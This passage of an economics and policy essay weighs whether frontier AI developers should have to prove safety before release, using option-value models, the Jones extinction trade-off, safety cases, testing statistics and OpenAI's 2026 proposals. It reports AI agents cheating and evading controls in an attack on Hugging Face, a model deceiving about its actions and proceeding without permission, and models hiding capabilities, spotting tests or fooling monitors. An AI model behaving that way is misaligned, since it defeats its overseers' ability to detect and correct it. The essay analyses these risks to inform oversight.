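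This uncertainty is a good reason not to write Hinton's figure into a law, but not a reason to treat the probability as zero, because low estimates are uncertain too. It also makes concrete evidence more valuable. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed why the Hugging Face attack had persuaded people when years of talk about extinction had not. One plausible reason is that people can inspect an incident and argue about its cause, but can do little with a private estimate except decide whether to trust it.

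### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks deep uncertainty about AI is a reason to go ahead with it. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argues that people in rich countries have lived through an unusually stable period and wrongly expect it to last. He thinks AI will end that stability, and that nobody can predict what will follow, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He accepts that extinction is possible, but considers every particular future a remote possibility. He also thinks people who keep reasoning about the distant future tend to become pessimistic, because it is easier to imagine how a society could break down than how a new one would work. Since great changes will come anyway, and rivals such as China won't wait, he concludes that America should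 proceed with AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied a few days later in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarised the argument as a claim that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain, and objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would know what it was going to do, but few people would find that comforting. He also argued that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and that anyone who gives a much lower figure needs specific reasons. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in three.

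Alexander is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety. His 50 per cent chance of extinction is less convincing, because the figure depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets a half if the only other outcome is survival, but 1 per cent if it is one of a hundred equally mysterious futures. Ignorance is no basis for choosing between these divisions, so both sides need reasons other than ignorance.

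Cowen could argue that people have feared many technologies and none has wiped out humanity. This has some weight, though if one had, nobody would be alive to record it. He could also say that if the future is so unpredictable, nobody can know that a restriction would make it better. That is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a halt, but it applies to him too, since he couldn't know that slowing AI down would sacrifice great benefits or let China win.

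Both men were writing before any AI agents had broken into another company. Researchers had long predicted that capable agents would cheat and evade controls to complete a task, and investigators have now documented hundreds of them doing so. Cowen can no longer say that people are only talking themselves into pessimism about that part of the argument. His doubts still apply to the much longer chain of events from a break-in to extinction.

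## How irreversible harm changes the calculation

People who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree on how dangerous it would have to be before a safety test was worth its cost. The formula given earlier compared releasing a model with holding it back. A test is less drastic than holding every model back, because most safe models pass, but it takes time and misses some dangerous ones. Requiring it pays when

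*p* × *s* × *r* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ***p*** | Chance that the model is dangerous | Unknown |
| ***s*** | Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | 0.6 |
| ***r*** | Share of the risk that stopping this developer removes | 1 |
| ***L*** | Loss from a dangerous model | 100,000 or 1,000 |
| ***C*** | Cost of the delay | 100 |
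| ***f*** | Chance that a safe model fails the test | 0.05 |
| ***V*** | Value of a safe model | 1,000 |

The left side is the expected harm that the test prevents, and the right side is the cost of the delay plus the expected value lost when safe models fail. The test is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.25 per cent with the larger loss, or about 23 per cent with the smaller one. These numbers are invented and serve only to show what the answer depends on.

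Irreversibility can greatly increase the loss from a harmful model because the damage continues for longer. Suppose a model does 1,000 units of damage a year. If its developer withdraws it after one year, the loss is 1,000 units. If nobody can withdraw it and the damage continues for a century, the loss is 100,000 units.

The answer also depends heavily on *r*. If rivals would soon release something similar, stopping this developer might remove only a tenth of the risk. With *r* at 0.1 and the larger loss, the threshold rises to about 2.5 per cent. With the smaller loss, the test wouldn't be worth running even if the model were certainly dangerous. A better test makes much less difference, since raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.9 in the original example lowers the threshold only from 0.25 to 0.17 per cent.

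In the formula, *p* is the chance that one particular model is dangerous. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 cover every model over many decades, so they can't be used directly as *p*. The formula also treats the decision as final, although a government can often wait, learn more and decide again.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knew how much people would value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers found that planners who ignore what they might learn later will make irreversible decisions too often. Henry showed that this holds even for planners who are indifferent to risk. The OECD describes the resulting "quasi-option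 value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a developer deciding whether to publish a model's files sees an 80 per cent chance of a benefit of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 300. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year of study would show which case is true, and waiting would reduce the benefit to 90, the developer could wait and publish only if the model was safe, which is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average.

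Waiting is better here only because publication is irreversible and the developer learns something during the year. If the developer learned nothing, it would face the same risk for a smaller benefit, and waiting would be worth 12 instead of 72. A pause therefore has no option value if nobody studies the model during it. If the developer kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it once the harm reached 30, releasing it immediately would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting.

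Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that the cost of a policy may be irreversible if it involves investment in equipment that serves only one purpose. If a licensing agency would be as hard to abolish as supporters of permissionless innovation fear, waiting before creating one also has option value. An expiry date in the law would weaken that argument for waiting.

Economists have since debated how far the 1974 result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than most economists recognise, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

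### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this reasoning to technologies such as AI. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The more capable it is by then, the more damage it does. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

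In their main example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and about 3 per cent after 40. Society does best by adopting the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 per cent a year to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. The better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its capability. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

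These figures depend on the example's assumptions, so they should not be treated as a timetable for AI. The example assumes that damage in a sector would be one to five times its output, and would last forever in half of the sectors using the technology. It also assumes that the new technology starts at the same quality as the old. Even after ten years, the slower-growing version is only about 6 per cent better, so society loses very little by waiting. A technology that was already much more useful than the old one would justify faster adoption.

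In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a technology too early because they ignore part of the damage to others. They show that a government can improve on this by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and keeping the technology out of high-damage sectors until the danger looks small enough. The default would then vary by use.

The argument so far assumes that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption in their wilderness example. The economist Joshua Gans dropped it in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods, and a planner can discover that AI is harmful only if people use it in the first. The more they use it, the more likely she is to find out.

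Suppose the benefit of full adoption is 1 in each period, the damage is 4 if AI is harmful, and the planner gives the second period 90 per cent of the weight of the first. If she could learn nothing, she should adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25 per cent. If she can learn and reverse her decision, she should adopt it fully up to a chance of about 39 per cent, because the risk she takes in the first period buys knowledge for the second. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 61 per cent, but it has a sign error.)

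If a decision-maker can't reverse adoption, the right choice depends on how likely she thought harm was at the start. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, she should hold adoption to about 70 per cent of its full scale, to limit the damage she might be stuck with. At 27 per cent, she should adopt about 45 per cent to find out whether the technology is harmful, although she would adopt nothing if she couldn't learn from doing so. Irreversibility can therefore give an optimist reason to slow down, while a moderate pessimist still has reason to experiment.

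The two models make different recommendations because they assume that evidence comes from different sources, and each assumption fits some harms. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and badly when people change their behaviour in response. In schools, for example, AI might at first make assessment harder and discourage students, but later give them personal tuition. Tests before release would miss the later effect. By contrast, OpenAI identified Astra's hacking ability before releasing the model.

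Gans also assumes that the planner survives the first period and can apply what she learned to the second. Yudkowsky expects no such second chance with superintelligence.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the paper's model, a regulator oversees a firm that may know more than she does and doesn't bear all the harm. She could use taxes, bans or more complicated rules, but a speed limit best protects society against the worst case. It caps how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date, and the regulator sets each cap using the latest evidence. The firm may go slower than the limit to keep its options open in case bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too.

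The result guarantees only that society does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology herself, using what she knows. If she knows little, that guarantee isn't worth much. She would also need to measure scale. It is easier to measure the number of users or the computing power used in training than the spread of files that anyone can copy.

### Growth against extinction

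In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1 per cent figure as an illustration.

He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or about six years of consumption at roughly $40,000 a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing that year of life is therefore an expected loss of 0.06 years of consumption. The extra growth is worth 0.10 years, so people should keep using the AI. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the expected loss would be 0.12 years and they should stop immediately.

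Life becomes more valuable relative to goods as people get richer. If AI carries a 1 per cent annual risk of killing everyone, people should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should continue for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, but the chance that everyone had died by then would be about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having taken a total risk of about 4 per cent.

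Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking for each of four possible improvements. In two of them, AI also halves mortality, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

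| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About 1** | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If risk aversion is 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk. Longer life is worth a much larger risk, because a person who avoids dying of cancer gains as much as one who avoids being killed by AI, and that gain doesn't shrink as people get richer.

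Many people would reject a 25 per cent risk of extinction however large the benefit. One reason they would disagree with Jones is that he treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that people who consider extinction worse would accept less risk.

As he notes, his model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Suppose AI would halve mortality but has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 should accept that gamble if the only alternative is never to use AI. But if two years of safety work would reduce the risk to 10 per cent, waiting would be much better. The table is therefore little help in deciding whether a developer should have to pass a test first.

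### The lives that delay costs

Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while officials review a model that would have led to a cure. Irreversibility alone is therefore not a reason for caution, and the cost of delay should include such deaths. In the original example with the larger loss, raising *C* from 100 to 1,000 increases the threshold from 0.25 to about 1.75 per cent.

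On Jones's assumptions, if AI would reduce annual mortality from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a year's delay would raise each person's risk of death by half a percentage point. Counting only people now alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than roughly half a percentage point. A reduction from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would be enough, but one from 0.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent would not.

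This probably overstates the case against delay. Most of the people better medicine would save are old, whereas extinction would also kill children and prevent later generations from being born. Holding back one model for three months also wouldn't necessarily delay a cure by three months, since scientists can keep working with the models they have. But a delay that prevents no harm isn't justified if it causes even a few deaths, so a government has to show that the time will be useful.

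### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Under this formula, a large enough loss makes the test worth requiring, however small the probability of danger. If *p* is one in a billion and *L* is a trillion, the left side is 600 and the right side is about 150. Anyone could then justify restricting any technology by imagining a bad enough disaster. Someone else could demand that developers hurry by arguing that AI has a tiny chance of preventing an even worse one. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning fanaticism.

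One reply is to assign the loss a finite value. At the $10 million that American agencies typically put on a life, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of losing all of them would be worth $80 million, which could pay for some testing but couldn't justify giving up a useful technology.

The limit disappears if governments count all future generations equally. In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the weight on the future increases, because an endless future is at stake. But if AI also halves mortality, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent. Laws shouldn't depend on a calculation whose result can change this much with one assumption.

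Another reply is to ignore any probability that nobody can support with evidence, such as a mechanism that experts can describe and partly test. This would stop people from blocking a technology by inventing a disaster. But governments would also neglect real dangers that nobody had studied yet, as Casper and colleagues warned.

Many supporters of restrictions say their case does not depend on tiny probabilities. Jones (2025) makes a similar argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, without counting future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios he considered, Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk was justified.

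The argument holds only if the probability of harm is substantial, since avoiding a one-in-a-million risk would be worth only $10 per person. It also depends on the spending being effective. The argument supports paying for safety, which a government could fund through research grants while still letting developers release models by default.

### The risks of stagnation

A society that stops developing technology may remain exposed to pandemics, wars and other dangers that it could have learned to control. Jones describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but not yet rich enough to spend enough on reducing them. If the model is right, slower growth could prolong this period.

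The danger of restricting AI depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year and AI would eliminate it. A two-year delay would add about 0.2 percentage points of risk, while a century's delay would add nearly 10. On these numbers, a short review could easily be worthwhile, but a permanent halt would be more dangerous than accepting a one-off 5 per cent risk from AI.

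Growth doesn't automatically make people safer. In Aschenbrenner's model, as Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it, risk keeps rising with consumption until society moves enough research into reducing it. If AI is the main new danger, building it faster could raise the risk before safety research catches up. The objection is also weaker against people like Ball and Mowshowitz, who would free most other technologies from regulation, which would leave many sources of growth open. It is much stronger against Yudkowsky's halt, which has no fixed end.

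## Whether a developer can show that a frontier model is safe

When Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 that developers should have to show that a new model is safe, a reader of his forum post objected that this would ban AI development, because nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like. The reader argued that the rule would make sense if engineers already knew that some types of model were safe and wanted developers to keep to those. Without that knowledge, officials would either enforce the rule literally, which would stop all development, or accept a substitute that had little to do with whether the model was dangerous. They might demand thousands of pages of paperwork, which only large companies could produce, or proof of something narrow, such as that the model never prints a racial slur.

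Developers can't literally prove that a frontier model is safe, but regulators in other industries don't ask for literal proof. They often ask for a safety case, a structured argument of the kind that safety-critical industries have historically used, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The developer has to supply evidence that meets a stated standard, and some models could meet a reasonable standard today. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Whether requiring developers to show safety amounts to a ban therefore depends on the standard of proof and the model's capabilities.

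Some people accept that the duty to show safety would stop the most capable models, and think it should. Russell's answer to developers who couldn't meet his criteria was "so be it". Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), complained that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow training only if the company could guarantee that it wouldn't interfere with other people's systems. If that is hard to guarantee, he considers it the company's problem. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general similarly asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards.

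A guarantee is a stricter standard than society applies to airlines, and it raises the original objection again. Mowshowitz himself would tolerate some expected damage if OpenAI could afford to pay for it and did, but not if the damage had no limit. That is close to Shavell's view of when liability is enough.

### From oil platforms to AI models

Safety cases grew out of British regulation of dangerous industries. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Britain began to license reactors and required operators to justify their safety to government inspectors. Britain extended this approach to offshore oil after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each platform's operator be required to identify the major hazards and show that it had controlled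 them. Under regulations made in 1992, a company couldn't run a platform unless the safety regulator had accepted its safety case.

Regulators in many industries used to check whether a design followed detailed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because it didn't encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. In a safety case, a developer has to explain why its results mean that the risk is acceptable, rather than just say that it followed the rules or ran the best available tests. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

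Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each one for an imaginary model:

- **Objectives** state how safe the system must be. In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year.
- **Arguments** break the objective into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks each of several dangerous capabilities.
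- **Evidence** supports those claims. It includes test results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much better prompts and tools could make the model.
- **Scope** says where the argument holds. The imaginary model stays on its developer's servers, and the case allows for a year's expected improvement in prompts and tools. If progress is faster than that, the developer needs a new case.

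One in ten million is a hundred times stricter than the thresholds suggested in *Affirmative safety*, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would meet it. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Such evidence is hard to get because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare.

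For AI, Clymer and colleagues recommend starting with the whole system and the setting it will run in. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions, for example that nobody can steal the model. It then examines each component, such as an agent together with the program that monitors it, and finally considers how the components could do harm in combination. The last step would have mattered at OpenAI in July 2026, when many agents worked together against Hugging Face. An analysis of one agent at a time could easily have missed that danger.

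### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for a model's safety into four types. They expect developers to rely on them roughly in the order shown here as models become more powerful.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Inability** | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Users find a capability that the testers missed |
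| **Control** | The restrictions around the model would prevent a catastrophe | The model or its users get around the restrictions |
| **Trustworthiness** | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | The model behaves differently outside the tests |
| **Deference** | Credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe | The advisers are mistaken or untrustworthy |

Inability arguments can be strong, but they stop working as models improve. *Safety Cases* points out that systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about Astra and cyberattacks, because it has said that Astra reached its Critical level.

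A control argument assumes that the model and some of its users are doing their best to cause a catastrophe. A team of testers, called a red team, acts as the model and those users and tries to defeat the restrictions. The testers have some advantages, since they know how the safeguards work and can try again after each failure. But a model that is better than people at many tasks might produce an escape plan that none of the testers had considered.

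Trustworthiness arguments, which claim that a model is safe because it can be trusted to behave well, would probably need fundamental research advances to work for advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm. During training, the company relies heavily on isolating models instead, and it now thinks frontier models should have no live internet access at that stage. OpenAI says alignment becomes more important after release, so its evidence of safety then has to depend more on a method it doesn't yet fully trust.

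Deference would let developers rely on AI advisers to judge a system that people no longer understood well enough to judge themselves. But someone would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy, which is the same kind of problem as showing that the original system is safe. That might be easier if the adviser were less capable than the model being judged.

### An example with biological weapons

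Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. It plans to keep the model on its own servers. Following the structure in *Safety Cases*, it would make an inability argument in these steps:

1. Biologists and security experts work out how someone could use the model to obtain a weapon, such as by asking it to plan the work or to explain why an experiment failed.
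2. They design harmless tasks that require the same skills, for example guiding a novice through growing a safe virus. A model that can't do these tasks shouldn't be able to help with the real thing.
3. They test the model with carefully written prompts and useful software. They also train it on examples of experts doing the tasks, in case it has skills that ordinary questions don't bring out.
4. The model still fails, and it fails at easier versions too, which suggests that it is well below the dangerous level.
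5. The developer keeps testing after release, since the model may learn from its users or gain new tools.

The evidence consists of the experts' list of routes to a weapon, the test results and the later monitoring. The weakest part is probably the inference that nobody can get this help from the model because the developer's testers couldn't. Clymer and colleagues expect a red team to miss some strategies, and say developers will find it hard to argue that their testers can match determined users. The extra training might also fail to reveal a skill, either because the examples cover only one way of doing a task when the model would be better at another, or because a sufficiently advanced model resists the training to hide what it can do. Researchers don't yet understand well when this kind of training is reliable.

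Some of these mistakes matter less if the model also fails easier tasks. If it can't explain a basic laboratory procedure, it doesn't matter much that the testers overlooked a clever prompt. A model that almost passes the full test leaves no such margin for error. The developer would also need a larger margin if it published the model's files, because anyone could then train the model further.

The harmless tasks can mislead, just as scores on written biology questions can. Even the laboratory trial with novices couldn't have supported an inability argument, because it was far too small to show that the risk was below 1 in 100,000.

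### What thousands of clean tests can show

Testing has a statistical limit even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials of a model under conditions that match its real use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these trials can't show that. In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million such trials.

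Real tests usually show less than this because the trials are neither independent nor representative. A developer that writes 30 questions and rewords each one a hundred times has 3,000 trials, but may learn little more than it would from the original 30. Users' requests also aren't a random sample, since someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works, and can then share the method. *Safety Cases* adds that a model's behaviour might change slowly over long periods of use, which a short test would miss.

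Engineers in other industries get past the limits of testing by combining tests with knowledge of how a system works, as aircraft makers do with the failure rates of parts. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, using several models that would all have to fail before anything terrible happened. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, and a second model that monitors it misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through once in a million tasks. If the monitor misses a tenth of the agent's dangerous actions because the same trick fools both models, one gets through in every 10,000 tasks. The argument then depends mostly on showing that the two models don't share weaknesses, which is hard if the same company trained them on similar data.

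A developer can also release the model to gradually more users and watch for failures. This produces far more trials than laboratory testing does, under realistic conditions, so it should appeal to people who think society learns by using technology. It works for failures that are small and visible at first, but doesn't help if the model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage.

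Models can also recognise tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects one, the trials aren't representative of its behaviour in use, and running more of the same kind won't fix that. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the model is good at spotting tests.

Failed tests are much more informative than passed ones, because a developer needs only a few failures to know that a model isn't ready. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Mowshowitz, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

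### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers evidence beyond the final answer. METR's investigators used such text to study the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

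This evidence is becoming less reliable. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* ("Researchers fired by OpenAI denounce the risks of AI") reports that in early September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The article also describes a letter from three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, who warned that the written reasoning could become opaque to human supervisors.

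OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it agreed with them that keeping frontier models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry. One reason for a joint commitment is that a company might gain an advantage from a model whose reasoning is more efficient but less readable.

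By the end of November, OpenAI had accepted a burden of proof in principle. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds, and says the criteria for going beyond the first should focus on monitorability. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details, nobody can tell how much the proposal would restrict a developer.

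### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI had made a more specific proposal two months earlier, on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards its successes. If the program rewards cheating, the training can encourage the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

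The documents should ideally amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. OpenAI thus partly concedes the point made against Wasil. It proposes requiring the best documentation available while researchers work on something better, which avoids a ban but leaves the standard of proof vague.

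The technical evidence would cover three areas, starting with how the company trains the model. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and decide what level of recognition would block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, because if they penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent explanations while continuing to cheat.

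To test containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments, using versions of the model taken from the training run, and fix the gaps they find. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Live monitoring should catch nearly all known types of misbehaviour, and the training run should pause automatically if the staff on duty don't respond to a high-priority alert in time.

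Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training") describes how people would review the case. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish its findings.

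These guidelines would have addressed several of the failures behind the Hugging Face attack, including OpenAI's slow response to early signs. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. They are also OpenAI's own rules, which it can change. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which meant slower releases.

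Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing known risks and dealing with each in turn, which gives no protection against a risk that isn't on the list. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Such an attempt shows that the company can't rely on the model's behaviour, even though the safeguard worked that time.

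### Warnings from older industries

Engineers who have worked with safety cases for longer have doubts about the method itself. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that it makes confirmation bias more likely. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. A reviewer who sees only their argument can check each claim but may not notice a danger they left out. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

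The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 leaking fuel caught fire on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified" without making this clear to the ministry.

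An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because the last one was. The Nimrod's basic design was decades old, but a new AI model may have capabilities that its predecessor lacked, so the assumption is even less reliable for AI. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026, as saying that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. This is one former employee's judgement, but he knew those reports well.

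Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" to focus everyone on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would use both, with the developer arguing that its system is safe, a competent outside team arguing that it is dangerous, and the evaluator deciding after hearing both sides, much as in a trial. They suggest several rounds of argument, partly in person, and public funding for the outside team so that the case against the system gets at least as much expert effort as the case for it. OpenAI's internal dissent applies the same idea, but its author works for the company that wants to continue training.

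Developers and regulators both need to know in advance what standard a safety case must meet. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to publish guidelines on how they will judge safety cases, turn these into precise requirements where possible, and set lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes. They also want auditors to keep investigating after approval and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. Such a rule might have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash.

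OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine some of its claims. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations whose work will complement its safety cases, Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

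- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong tests don't provoke it.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If Apollo finds clear evidence against any of these claims, OpenAI's case will be seriously weakened. If it finds none, that result will still be subject to the limits of testing. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

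## Whether a public agency would use approval power well

If developers don't judge their own safety cases, the obvious alternative is a government agency with the power to refuse approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether such an agency could work for frontier models.

Required testing and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Because a drug company needs the FDA's approval, the agency can tell it how to run its trials. The agency usually wants more evidence than the company would otherwise gather, so the company tests more. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to behave well, since it will need the agency's approval again. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks.

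### What made drug approval workable

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that drug approval relies on. Frontier models meet some of them much better than others.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| **A defined product** | A particular molecule | A model that people can retrain or connect to new tools |
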